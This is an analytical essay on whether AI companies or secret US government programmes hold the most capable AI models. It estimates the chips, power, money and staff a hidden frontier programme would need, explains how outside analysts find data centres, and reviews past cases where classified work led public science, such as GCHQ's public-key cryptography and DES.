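# Who holds the most capable AI: companies or classified government programmes, and what this means for defence access

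## The question, the possible answers and the terms

Since the early 2020s a handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built the most capable general-purpose AI systems that the public knows of. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want these systems for work such as planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and the United States Department of Defense buys them from these companies. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, the name used in its recent budget papers.) Some people suspect that the government secretly has something better, and they have some basis for this, since classified work has at times been more advanced than public science. If they are right, the military's contracts with AI companies matter much less than they seem to; otherwise, the armed forces depend on firms they do not control for a central technology.

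Outsiders cannot settle the question because both companies and governments hide information. A company may have an unreleased model, which it has trained and may use or test internally but has not offered to the public. After the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) suggested that the best American companies might now be wary of showing their strongest work. That same month, President Trump ordered officials to set up tests that identify the most capable new models for government review. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out that these benchmarks may never become public. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and electronic-intelligence agency, makes the decision on each model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.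 An official comparison of the leading models may therefore exist that very few people can read.

### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached by anyone at the time. "Anyone" includes governments, so a secret model could move the frontier without the public noticing.

Making a frontier model takes compute (computing power, in chips and running time), a very large amount of data, and researchers who know how to combine the two. In the first and longest stage, thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers inside a network, called the model weights, until it predicts text well. Developers then train the network further, on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers, so that it can do things like write software or analyse a report. This later training also affects which requests the model declines,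 and the share it declines is its refusal rate. *The Hidden AI Frontier* put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney published the article in AI Frontiers in the months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

The weights are a set of files, and whoever holds them can run the model without its maker, given enough suitable chips. Most customers never hold them. They send requests to the supplier's servers and receive answers, and the supplier can update the model, restrict it or switch it off. For example, Anthropic responded to the export controls of June 2026 by shutting off access to the two models for everyone, Axios reported. Customers using Anthropic's servers could do nothing about it. A customer with its own copy would still have had a working model, whatever its legal position.

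In a middle arrangement, a supplier installs a copy of its model inside a government facility, and the contract determines who may change it. An agency that obtained a company's weights, by agreement or by theft, would have only that one model. It would still need the compute, data and researchers to build a successor.

### How the US government keeps a programme secret

American officials classify information under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces. Information is confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order covers scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, which could include an AI model. But it applies only to information that the government owns or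 controls, or that was produced by or for it. A model that a company trains for itself does not become classified just by being powerful. Officials can normally keep information classified for up to 25 years, so a model that an agency trained in 2026 could stay out of the public record until 2051.

A classified network is a government computer network that is cut off from the public internet and approved to carry secret or top-secret information. An analyst working on one cannot reach a company's public servers, so someone must first install the model inside the network, and the installed version may be older than the one on general sale. The model can use secret information without any change to its weights, through a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Fortune (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian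 Gulf. The system finds the relevant passages in a secure library of intelligence reports and passes them with the question to a commercial model, which writes the answer.

A special access programme is a classified programme whose details, and sometimes existence, only a short list of people know; a clearance alone does not give access. Under Obama's order, only a few top officials, such as the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, can normally create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary controls are not enough. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, distinguishes programmes whose existence officials may admit from "unacknowledged" ones, whose existence is classified. For the most sensitive, called "waived" programmes, the department need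 inform only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees. Intelligence agencies have an equivalent, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* confirms that some of those are unacknowledged too. So if an official with a top-secret clearance has never heard of a secret AI model, that is only weak evidence that none exists. Special access programmes do leave written records, because the statute in OpenJurist's *10 USC 119* requires a yearly report to the defence committees with a description, milestones and costs for each programme, though waived programmes are not reported in the normal form.

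The size of secret budgets is much easier to find than their contents. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) puts the Department of Defense's fiscal 2025 request for classified programmes at $89.9 billion, 10.6% of its discretionary request, but warns that some classified programmes may not carry the label. Research spending matters most here, and the classified line in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) rises from $37.2 billion in fiscal 2026 to a requested $58.7 billion in fiscal 2027. For intelligence, the government publishes only totals. The fiscal 2027 request is $81.9 billion for the national programme, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), and $50.0 billion for the military one, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget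 Request*. These sums overlap, so they can't be added together. Money is also listed under other names. About $52.3 billion of the Air Force department's 2027 request would go to other agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*.

A billion-dollar training run could be hidden in any of these budgets, but they also pay for satellites, aircraft and everything else that is secret, so their growth is not evidence of a hidden AI model. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $2.4 billion under the heading "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which is the nearest thing to a public clue. The public explanation is that the money will accelerate disruptive capabilities, and the details are classified. It could fund a new model, or weapons and software built around somebody else's model.

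### Four possible answers

The simplest possibility is a company lead, in which private firms have the most capable models and the government buys what they sell. If so, one would expect large public contracts, officials pressing for faster adoption, and classified networks running the same models as the commercial market or slightly older ones. One would also expect the government to fight hard over a supplier's terms, because it would have no better alternative.

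A second possibility is private access, in which companies still lead but the government quietly receives stronger versions than the public does. Acharya and Delaney described systems inside company labs that were "considerably ahead" of public ones. The government also has a channel for early access. Trump's order provides for it to test new models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners, in the wording quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. A month's head start is a modest form of private access, though, and Nolan reported that officials wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early versions. A larger advantage would show up in contracts for models that aren't on any price list, or in government users' descriptions of abilities that the public version lacks. A less restricted model can also be mistaken for a stronger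 one, because a version that refuses fewer requests may be more useful to an intelligence agency without being more capable.

The strongest version of the suspicion is that a secret programme has trained a general model more capable than any company's. Such a programme would need chips, electricity, money and some of the few people who know how to do the work, and each of these could leave a trace. Agencies with such a model would also have little reason to pay for worse ones, except as cover or because too few people were allowed to use the secret one. Contributors to an undated discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, mostly rejected the idea on these grounds ("USG" is the US government). One argued that the compute would be hard to hide and the talent hard to get, and that people who tell such stories always heard them from someone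 who cannot name a source. These are opinions from people close to the AI industry, who may underestimate what governments can conceal, but the argument about compute can be checked.

Some evidence will fit several answers. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for government-owned data centres secure enough for top-secret intelligence work. A government would want such data centres whether it meant to train its own frontier model or to run many copies of commercial models on secret data. The same report also describes the department hurrying to adopt commercial models.

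Finally, the government may have a narrow lead, meaning that it is ahead only in specialised tools, such as those for codebreaking or analysing radar and sonar signals. Its advantages in these fields are decades of experience and recordings that no company can obtain. A specialised model may need little compute and a small team, so its builders could hide it far more easily than a general one. Agencies would probably guard these tools while openly buying general models. A narrow lead, a company lead and private access could all be true at once. Only the secret programme contradicts the claim that companies hold the most capable general model.

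### Having a model, having access and using it well

People arguing about who is ahead often fail to distinguish between having the most capable model, having access to it, and being able to use it well. A company with the best model can refuse to sell it to an army, and even an army with a contract for it may have no network to run it on.

Defence access means the ability of armed forces and intelligence agencies to use a model. It covers which version they can use, on which network and for which purposes, and how sure they can be that it will stay available. The Department of Defense asks suppliers to accept "all lawful purposes", a contract term under which the law, not the supplier, sets the limits on use. It can also impose a severe sanction, the supply-chain-risk designation, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security and bars the supplier from covered defence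 systems and contracts. Both the contract term and the designation figured in the department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump issued a memorandum in June 2026 directing agencies to make sure that nobody, including commercial suppliers, can without prior approval disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. Such an instruction makes most sense if the systems come from outside government.

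Buying licences for a model does not ensure that a military can use it well. Generous, Cook and Pruet, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025) that there was "little ability" to use the most powerful models for a broad range of important defence needs. They blamed mainly a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. The department's own budget overview of April 2026 describes its chip clusters as fragmented and disconnected. A military with the second-best model, good data and trained staff might well get more from AI than one with the best model but without good data or trained staff.

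### How to weigh missing evidence

No public evidence establishes that a secret frontier programme exists. How strongly this counts against there being one depends on how likely a real programme would be to stay hidden. Generous and colleagues warn that a lack of public disclosure "should not provide comfort", because other countries would hide any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage. That warning is fair and applies to an American programme too, but the lack of evidence is still some reason to doubt that a secret programme exists.

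Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Write H for "a secret programme has the most capable general model" and S for "years of searching have turned up no good sign of it". Then:

P(H given S) = P(S given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S given H) × P(H) + P(S given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the programme exists. They think a real programme would have a 50% chance of staying hidden. If there were no programme, they would expect silence 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for false alarms. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and the bottom is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.905. Silence therefore lowers their estimate from 10% to about 5.5%.

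The result depends on the chance of staying hidden. If a programme needed so many chips and so much power that it had only a 10% chance of escaping notice, the same silence would cut the belief to about 1.2%. If secrecy were so good that silence was 95% likely whether or not a programme existed, the belief would stay at exactly 10%. Silence should not raise the belief, because it is no more likely if a programme exists than if none does, so it is a mistake to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of a well-kept secret. A small team could build a narrow codebreaking tool on modest hardware, so the chance of staying hidden is high and silence is almost no evidence of whether such a tool exists.

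Finding no trace of a classified programme is evidence against its existence only if somebody has looked in a way that could have found one. The chances of hiding different traces can be multiplied only if they are independent. If a programme had an even chance of hiding its spending and, independently, an even chance of hiding its staff, it would hide both one time in four. But if a single security office concealed both, and either succeeded at both or failed at both, the chance would still be one in two. Power stations and chip factories are a better test because much of what happens there is outside that office's control.

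## What a secret frontier programme would need in chips, power, money and people

Outsiders can estimate fairly well how many chips and how much power and money a secret frontier programme would need, but they know much less about the people it would need.

### Who owns the chips

In 2019 governments and universities owned most of the world's known AI computing power. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated web searches, used a language model to extract chip counts, checked each candidate by hand and added entries from public supercomputer rankings. They included a machine if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time.

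Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the world in 2019 with 27,648 Nvidia chips and hardware worth about $200 million. Public bodies' share of the computing performance in the dataset fell from about 60% that year to about 15% in 2025, when companies held about 80%. Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest known publicly owned machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance and cost $600 million. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

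The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues still think the shift towards companies is real, partly because governments usually publicise their machines more than companies do, so the missing machines are probably mostly private. That reasoning holds for Summit and El Capitan, which the Department of Energy advertises, but not for a machine inside a special access programme, which no web search would find.

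Counting chips sold is a better check, because the total includes any that went to a secret buyer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of the remainder is hard to trace. Epoch AI attributes a "significant minority" of chips to "Other" customers, a group that excludes the big cloud companies, the frontier developers and Chinese buyers. An agency that bought its own chips could be in this group.

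The companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.6 million. The total is about 6.1 million, and Epoch AI counts roughly 15 million delivered by chip makers by late 2025. More than half of the world's AI compute was therefore not used by these five developers, which leaves plenty of room for an unidentified user.

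The largest known AI data centres all belong to companies. The record for the biggest has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and every holder has been a commercial site. A November 2026 report by Ben Cottier, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American one's computing capacity, with 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*) against 1.1 million (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*). But US export controls bar Huawei from buying the best American chips. An American agency could buy them, so China's difficulties are weak evidence of what a secret American programme could build.

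### What one training run takes

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a 2026 frontier run would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, since the leading companies rarely publish the real numbers.

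The number of chips then follows from how fast each one works and for how long:

Chips = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds)

An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit number format that, as far as Epoch knows, most frontier runs use. Chips fall short of this peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of it, as Pilz and colleagues assume, and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each H100 completes about 6.8 × 10^21 operations and the run needs about 366,000 of them. Fewer would be needed with newer, faster chips. Colossus 2's first 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors count as 278,000 H100-equivalents, so about 145,000 GB200s would be enough.

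Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts (MW) of power for 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. At that rate, a site with 366,000 H100-equivalents would need 311 MW before cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes these add 40% for most owners, which would bring the site's peak demand to about 435 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

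Building and equipping a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power in Epoch's model, so this one would cost $11.8 billion. Renting is cheaper for a single run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At that price, the run, which takes 366,000 chips for 2,400 hours, would cost between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion. The programme would either build or rent, so the two sums should not be added. If it built, it would still have the chips afterwards.

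The same assumptions give the cost of smaller runs:

| Training run | FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Computing power | Cost to build | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 2026 frontier run | 2.5 × 10^27 | 366,000 | 311 MW | $11.8 billion | $1.3–2.6 billion |
| Run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 | 73,000 | 62 MW | $2.4 billion | $260–530 million |
| One-tenth of the 2026 run | 2.5 × 10^26 | 37,000 | 31 MW | $1.2 billion | $130–260 million |
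| One-thousandth of the 2026 run | 2.5 × 10^24 | 370 | 0.3 MW | $12 million | $1.3–2.6 million |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the chips achieved only 20% of their peak, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for the main stage of training, every figure for chips, power and money would double. A programme that could wait 200 days for training to finish would need half the chips.

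To lead, a secret programme would need much more compute than one final training run uses, because developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. If the proportions were similar, a secret programme whose final run cost $1.3–2.6 billion would spend roughly $6–27 billion on research compute in total.

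OpenAI's computing stock gives a second estimate. The company used about half of its 2025 compute for research and the rest for serving customers. A secret programme has no customers, so to match OpenAI's research capacity at the end of 2025 it would have needed about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At the rates above, that capacity would require 740 MW and $28 billion.

### Whether secret budgets could pay for it

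The US government could afford the $11.8 billion site, which would take 14% of the $81.9 billion requested for national intelligence in fiscal 2027, or 20% of the $58.7 billion requested for classified military research. An agency could spread the cost over the roughly two years it takes to build a big data centre. The $28 billion version would take a third of the national intelligence request. That money would be hard to find without cutting something large, such as a satellite programme, and the few members of Congress who oversee secret spending would presumably notice.

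Only one budget line, the $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", looks like possible evidence of a secret frontier programme. The amount happens to match the estimated price of a site that could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days, and it might also be enough to rent the chips for one 2026 run. But it would not cover the experiments that make such a run worth attempting, so on its own it is too small to put the government ahead.

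OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than 60% of the national intelligence request. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that training costs also grow quickly, by 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, the cost of renting the chips for a final training run would rise from $1.3–2.6 billion in 2026 to $16–32 billion in 2028. Companies can raise such sums from customers and investors, while a secret programme can only ask for more public money. An agency might therefore be able to afford to match the companies once, but not for several years in a row.

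### Whether outsiders would notice the site

Epoch AI's analysts find data centres by following up announcements, news reports and social media posts, then studying satellite images and permits. They look for three features together: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Builders normally need air-pollution permits for diesel generators, and many local governments put these permits online. From the number and size of the fans, the analysts estimate how much heat the cooling can remove and hence how much power the chips draw. Epoch AI believes these power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. The analysts sometimes use drone video and thermal images to tell whether a site is running.

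The Horinger site shows how much analysts can learn from a distance. They saw builders clear the land in October 2023. In June 2025 they judged that the first building was running, because coloured smears on a satellite image showed that some of its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 they saw what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers, and in May they took parked cars as one of the signs that a second building had started operating. However, Huawei was not hiding the site. Officials held a ceremony when work began, and the local government announced progress.

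Nobody seems to have properly tested how many known sites analysts would miss if they searched without tips. The closest figure is the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI's project covers. That share was about 15% when the project started in late 2025, and Epoch put it at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This is not the chance of finding a hidden site, and it understates that chance for a large new American site, because Epoch concentrates on those. But Epoch's searches often begin with a tip. Its analysts recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after reading in the New York Times that Amazon had data centres there, and a secret site would not be announced.

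Even famous sites are hard to measure. Colossus 2's power is 1,246 MW in one Epoch AI list, a third more than the figure in the worked example. Epoch's analysts once estimated an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site because they had mistaken its type of cooling. Some Amazon buildings house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

An agency could also split a training run across several sites, so that a search for one enormous building would miss it. Epoch warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and five sites of 87 MW would provide the 435 MW in the example. Pilz and colleagues note that companies have reportedly trained models across several data centres, including Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Splitting a run makes it harder to manage, and the links between the sites would have to carry a lot of data.

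The chip order would be easy to miss in the statistics. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, and the whole secret programme would need less than a fifth of that. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute alone runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, a range more than twice the size of the programme. Hidden purchases do sometimes show up in trade data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes a September 2026 analysis of such data that is consistent with over $3 billion of chips smuggled to China through Malaysia. But smuggled chips cross borders and leave customs records, while an American agency could buy at home. Its main risk of exposure would be the supplier's staff, some of whom would have to know about the order.

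Satellite images can show a building without showing who uses it. Epoch often cannot tell which AI company rents a site that it has measured in detail. An agency might therefore do better to hide the purpose of an ordinary-looking data centre than to hide the data centre itself. A single government site built for frontier training probably had a low chance of staying hidden, perhaps close to the 10% in the earlier example, so by Bayes' rule the lack of any sighting is strong evidence against such a site. Computing split among small sites or rented from a company could easily have had a 50% or greater chance of staying hidden, so the lack of a sighting is much weaker evidence against it.

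### Where the people are

There is less public evidence about people than about chips. The best indirect sign of where experienced staff work is who has trained large models. Pilz and colleagues cite a count in which universities' share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Companies, mostly American, have carried out the great majority of training runs. A secret programme would therefore have to recruit from those companies or let its own staff learn by trial and error, which uses up compute.

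Pay would make recruiting difficult. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while AI companies have offered a few star researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars or more. An agency could avoid the scale by hiring through a contractor, and some people would accept less money for work they thought important. Recruiting dozens of people seems plausible, but quietly hiring several hundred of the world's best-paid specialists seems harder.

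In the early 1940s, nuclear physicists suddenly stopped publishing, which was a clue to secret work. The equivalent today would be a group of leading AI researchers leaving their companies and disappearing from conferences, papers and the credits for new models. There is no well-known case of this, but nobody seems to have made a systematic count. Silence is also a weaker clue now because AI companies publish less than they used to, so a researcher who stops publishing has probably just joined one. And a programme that trained unknown graduates, or gave security clearances to people who kept their company jobs, would cause no disappearances.

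Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, who would be natural recruits for a secret programme, wrote in November 2025 that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment had the "scale of effort" needed to avoid being surprised by other countries' breakthroughs. They proposed the nation's first "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility that would run AI agents built on frontier models. They were arguing for investment in laboratories like their own, which gave them a reason to stress what was missing, and they might not have known about a special access programme.

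The shortage of people may also come to matter less. Generous and colleagues suggest that strategic advantage could soon depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful computing, because AI agents can do more of the research. An agency could use commercial models to help build a secret one, but the companies' researchers can use those models too, along with their employers' unreleased ones.

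### Ways around these obstacles

An agency could rent computing from a commercial cloud without constructing a new building or ordering chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the frontier this way. Hardware needs therefore do not rule out a secret programme, but the agency would still need researchers and money. The cloud company would also have to set aside hundreds of thousands of chips that other customers wanted, and keep the arrangement secret.

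Cloud companies also run government regions, which are separate groups of data centres for government customers, some of them for classified work. The ownership figures can hide this use, because Pilz and colleagues sort machines by owner. A data centre that Amazon owned but only intelligence agencies used would normally count as private. A government region could hide a training run better than the ordinary cloud, because its staff already have clearances. It would also be a convenient place for a company to install a stronger model than it sells to the public. Installing a model needs far fewer chips than training one and no rival research team, so government regions support the case for private access more than the case for a secret programme.

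The national laboratories have their own machines and long experience of secret work. If El Capitan also has 22% of Colossus's performance in 8-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. It could repeat the Grok 4 run in about five and a half months if it did nothing else. The assumed 2026 run would take it about two years and three months, and by then, on current trends, the companies' runs would be around 40 times larger. But a newer machine with 100,000 GB200 chips would finish the 2026 run in under five months. A laboratory could train a respectable general model, or a very good specialised one, but El Capitan alone could not have kept the government ahead.

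An agency might avoid training its own frontier model by stealing a company's weights or persuading the company to hand them over. Companies would still be the source of the most capable AI, and a voluntary transfer of an unreleased model is a form of private access. With either route, the agency could train its copy further on secret data and overtake the company at the tasks that data covers. An agency with the weights of several leading models could also choose the best one for each job, which no single company can do. But the copies would soon fall behind newer models, and the agency would have to obtain new weights.

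A weaker form of copying is to train a model on another model's answers, which can help a follower catch up cheaply. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude, so this copying was evidently detected.

The measurements are least able to rule out a secret method that needs much less compute. If it needed a tenth as much, a 2026-level model would take 37,000 H100-equivalents, 31 MW and about $1.2 billion. One modest data centre could house and power the chips, and any of the large classified budgets could cover the cost. Government researchers could also read everything the companies published without sharing their own work.

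Finding a more efficient training method is the secret programme's best hope, but it would take a good deal of luck. Developers usually find better methods by running many experiments, which is why final training runs take such a small share of their research compute. The companies have more chips and more researchers looking for such methods. If they found the same one, they could apply it to runs ten times larger than the agency's. The agency would therefore need a discovery that was both large and hard for the companies to repeat. That seems unlikely, although the probability can't be estimated from chip counts.

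A specialised tool would be easier to build in secret. A model for one kind of radar signal might take a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run. It would then need about 370 H100-equivalents, which draw as much power as about 250 American homes and could fit in an existing government computer room.

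## Past cases in which classified work was ahead of public science

Chip counts cannot rule out a secret discovery that allows training with far less computing power. Governments have made comparable discoveries and kept them secret for years, most clearly in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. They have also hidden projects that employed more than 100,000 people. In other fields, including computing, companies overtook governments.

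### Codes and ciphers

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. In the best-known version, RSA, the receiver might choose the prime numbers 3 and 11 and publish their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into its primes can work out the 7, but real keys are hundreds of digits long and very hard to split.

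James Ellis, who worked for the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, argued in a classified paper in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls his version, which needed enormous tables, "thoroughly impractical". His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially RSA, in 1973. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson added a way for two people to agree on a key in public. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA in 1977. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea, four on RSA and two on key agreement.

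Outsiders learned of this from GCHQ itself, which began to put six papers from 1970–87 online in December 1997. Diffie accepts that the agency's staff invented the method in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. But GCHQ had made little use of its lead. The public inventions became the foundation of most everyday internet security, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

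Classified work had a longer lead in the case of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed around 1974 after a bank asked it to secure cash-machine messages. The US government made DES a national standard in 1977. The cipher scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds, using eight small lookup tables. The tables were public, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen them. Many people suspected that the NSA, which had advised IBM, wanted a hidden weakness.

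Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the tables to resist it. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Before each table lookup, the cipher combines message bits with key bits. The same key bits go into both messages, so they cancel out when the attacker compares the two. If a given difference going into a table often produces the same difference coming out, the attacker can predict how the differences will spread through the rounds. The attacker can then deduce parts of the key from the pairs that match the prediction.

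IBM's rules kept such predictions unreliable. For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same output difference, so a prediction for one table would be right at most a quarter of the time. The rules also made differences affect an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. The best version of the attack has to predict 12 rounds, or about 19 tables. If the tables behave independently, which is a simplification, the chance of predicting them all is at most (1/4)^19, or one in 275 billion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated that their attack on the full cipher would need about 160 trillion chosen messages.

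After talks with the NSA, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret because it would have worked against many countries' ciphers. The secret lasted about 16 years. Biham and Shamir began working on the idea in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Soon afterwards, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke a version of DES with only eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but other researchers had already worked out several of his rules from the published tables. His account also shows that a company can share a technical secret with the government and keep it from everyone else, as AI companies would do under private access.

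By 2010, academic codebreakers had caught up with at least one government team. In May 2012, security researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had mostly infected computers in Iran and could disguise itself as a Windows update. To make this disguise possible, its makers had attacked MD5, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint. They prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, got a Microsoft system to sign the harmless one, and copied the signature to the other. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel.

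Marc Stevens of CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, reconstructed part of Flame's attack on MD5 within days. Nobody had published this variant, and he said it had taken "world-class cryptanalysis". But Chinese researchers had publicly broken MD5 in 2004, and Stevens and his colleagues had published a more flexible attack in 2007 and released working software in June 2009. Flame's makers apparently carried out their attack in February 2010. Stevens thought they might have started work before his software came out, in which case they developed their attack in parallel with the public research, but not clearly ahead of it.

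A fuller reconstruction made the work look less impressive. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, found "no indications at all of superior techniques". They estimated that each attempt took about 2^49.3 basic MD5 operations, roughly 27 times the 2^44.55 needed for the best published attack. They doubt that the agency was saving its best methods for something else, because no public tool could then detect such attacks, and a team that wanted to hide its skill could have used the free software. Still, one piece of spyware is a small sample of what an agency can do. By 2026 the agencies also had competition from companies' AI models, which were finding weaknesses in ciphers too.

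### Spy satellites and stealth aircraft

Reconnaissance satellites put the US government decades ahead of anything the public could buy. The CIA and the Air Force ran the CORONA satellites under cover of a scientific programme called Discoverer. In August 1960 an aircraft caught a capsule of film dropped from one of them. The first pictures showed objects about 12 metres across. By 1966 another secret satellite, GAMBIT, could show objects about 60 centimetres across. The first civilian satellite for photographing land, Landsat 1, went up in 1972 and could not show anything smaller than about 80 metres. Companies could not sell one-metre pictures from their own satellites until 1999, more than 30 years after GAMBIT.

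The satellites' existence was poorly concealed. Newspapers wrote about them in the 1960s, and President Carter acknowledged them in 1978, although President Clinton did not declassify CORONA's pictures until 1995. The Soviet Union had its own from 1962, so the United States had a long lead over companies but not over its main rival. The government helped create that lead by controlling the rockets at first and by not allowing companies to sell sharp pictures until the early 1990s.

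Stealth aircraft reflect so little radar energy that defenders struggle to detect them. Lockheed's secret test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, and its successor, the F-117, followed in June 1981. The Department of Defense did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988. The first foreign stealth fighter, China's J-20, entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117.

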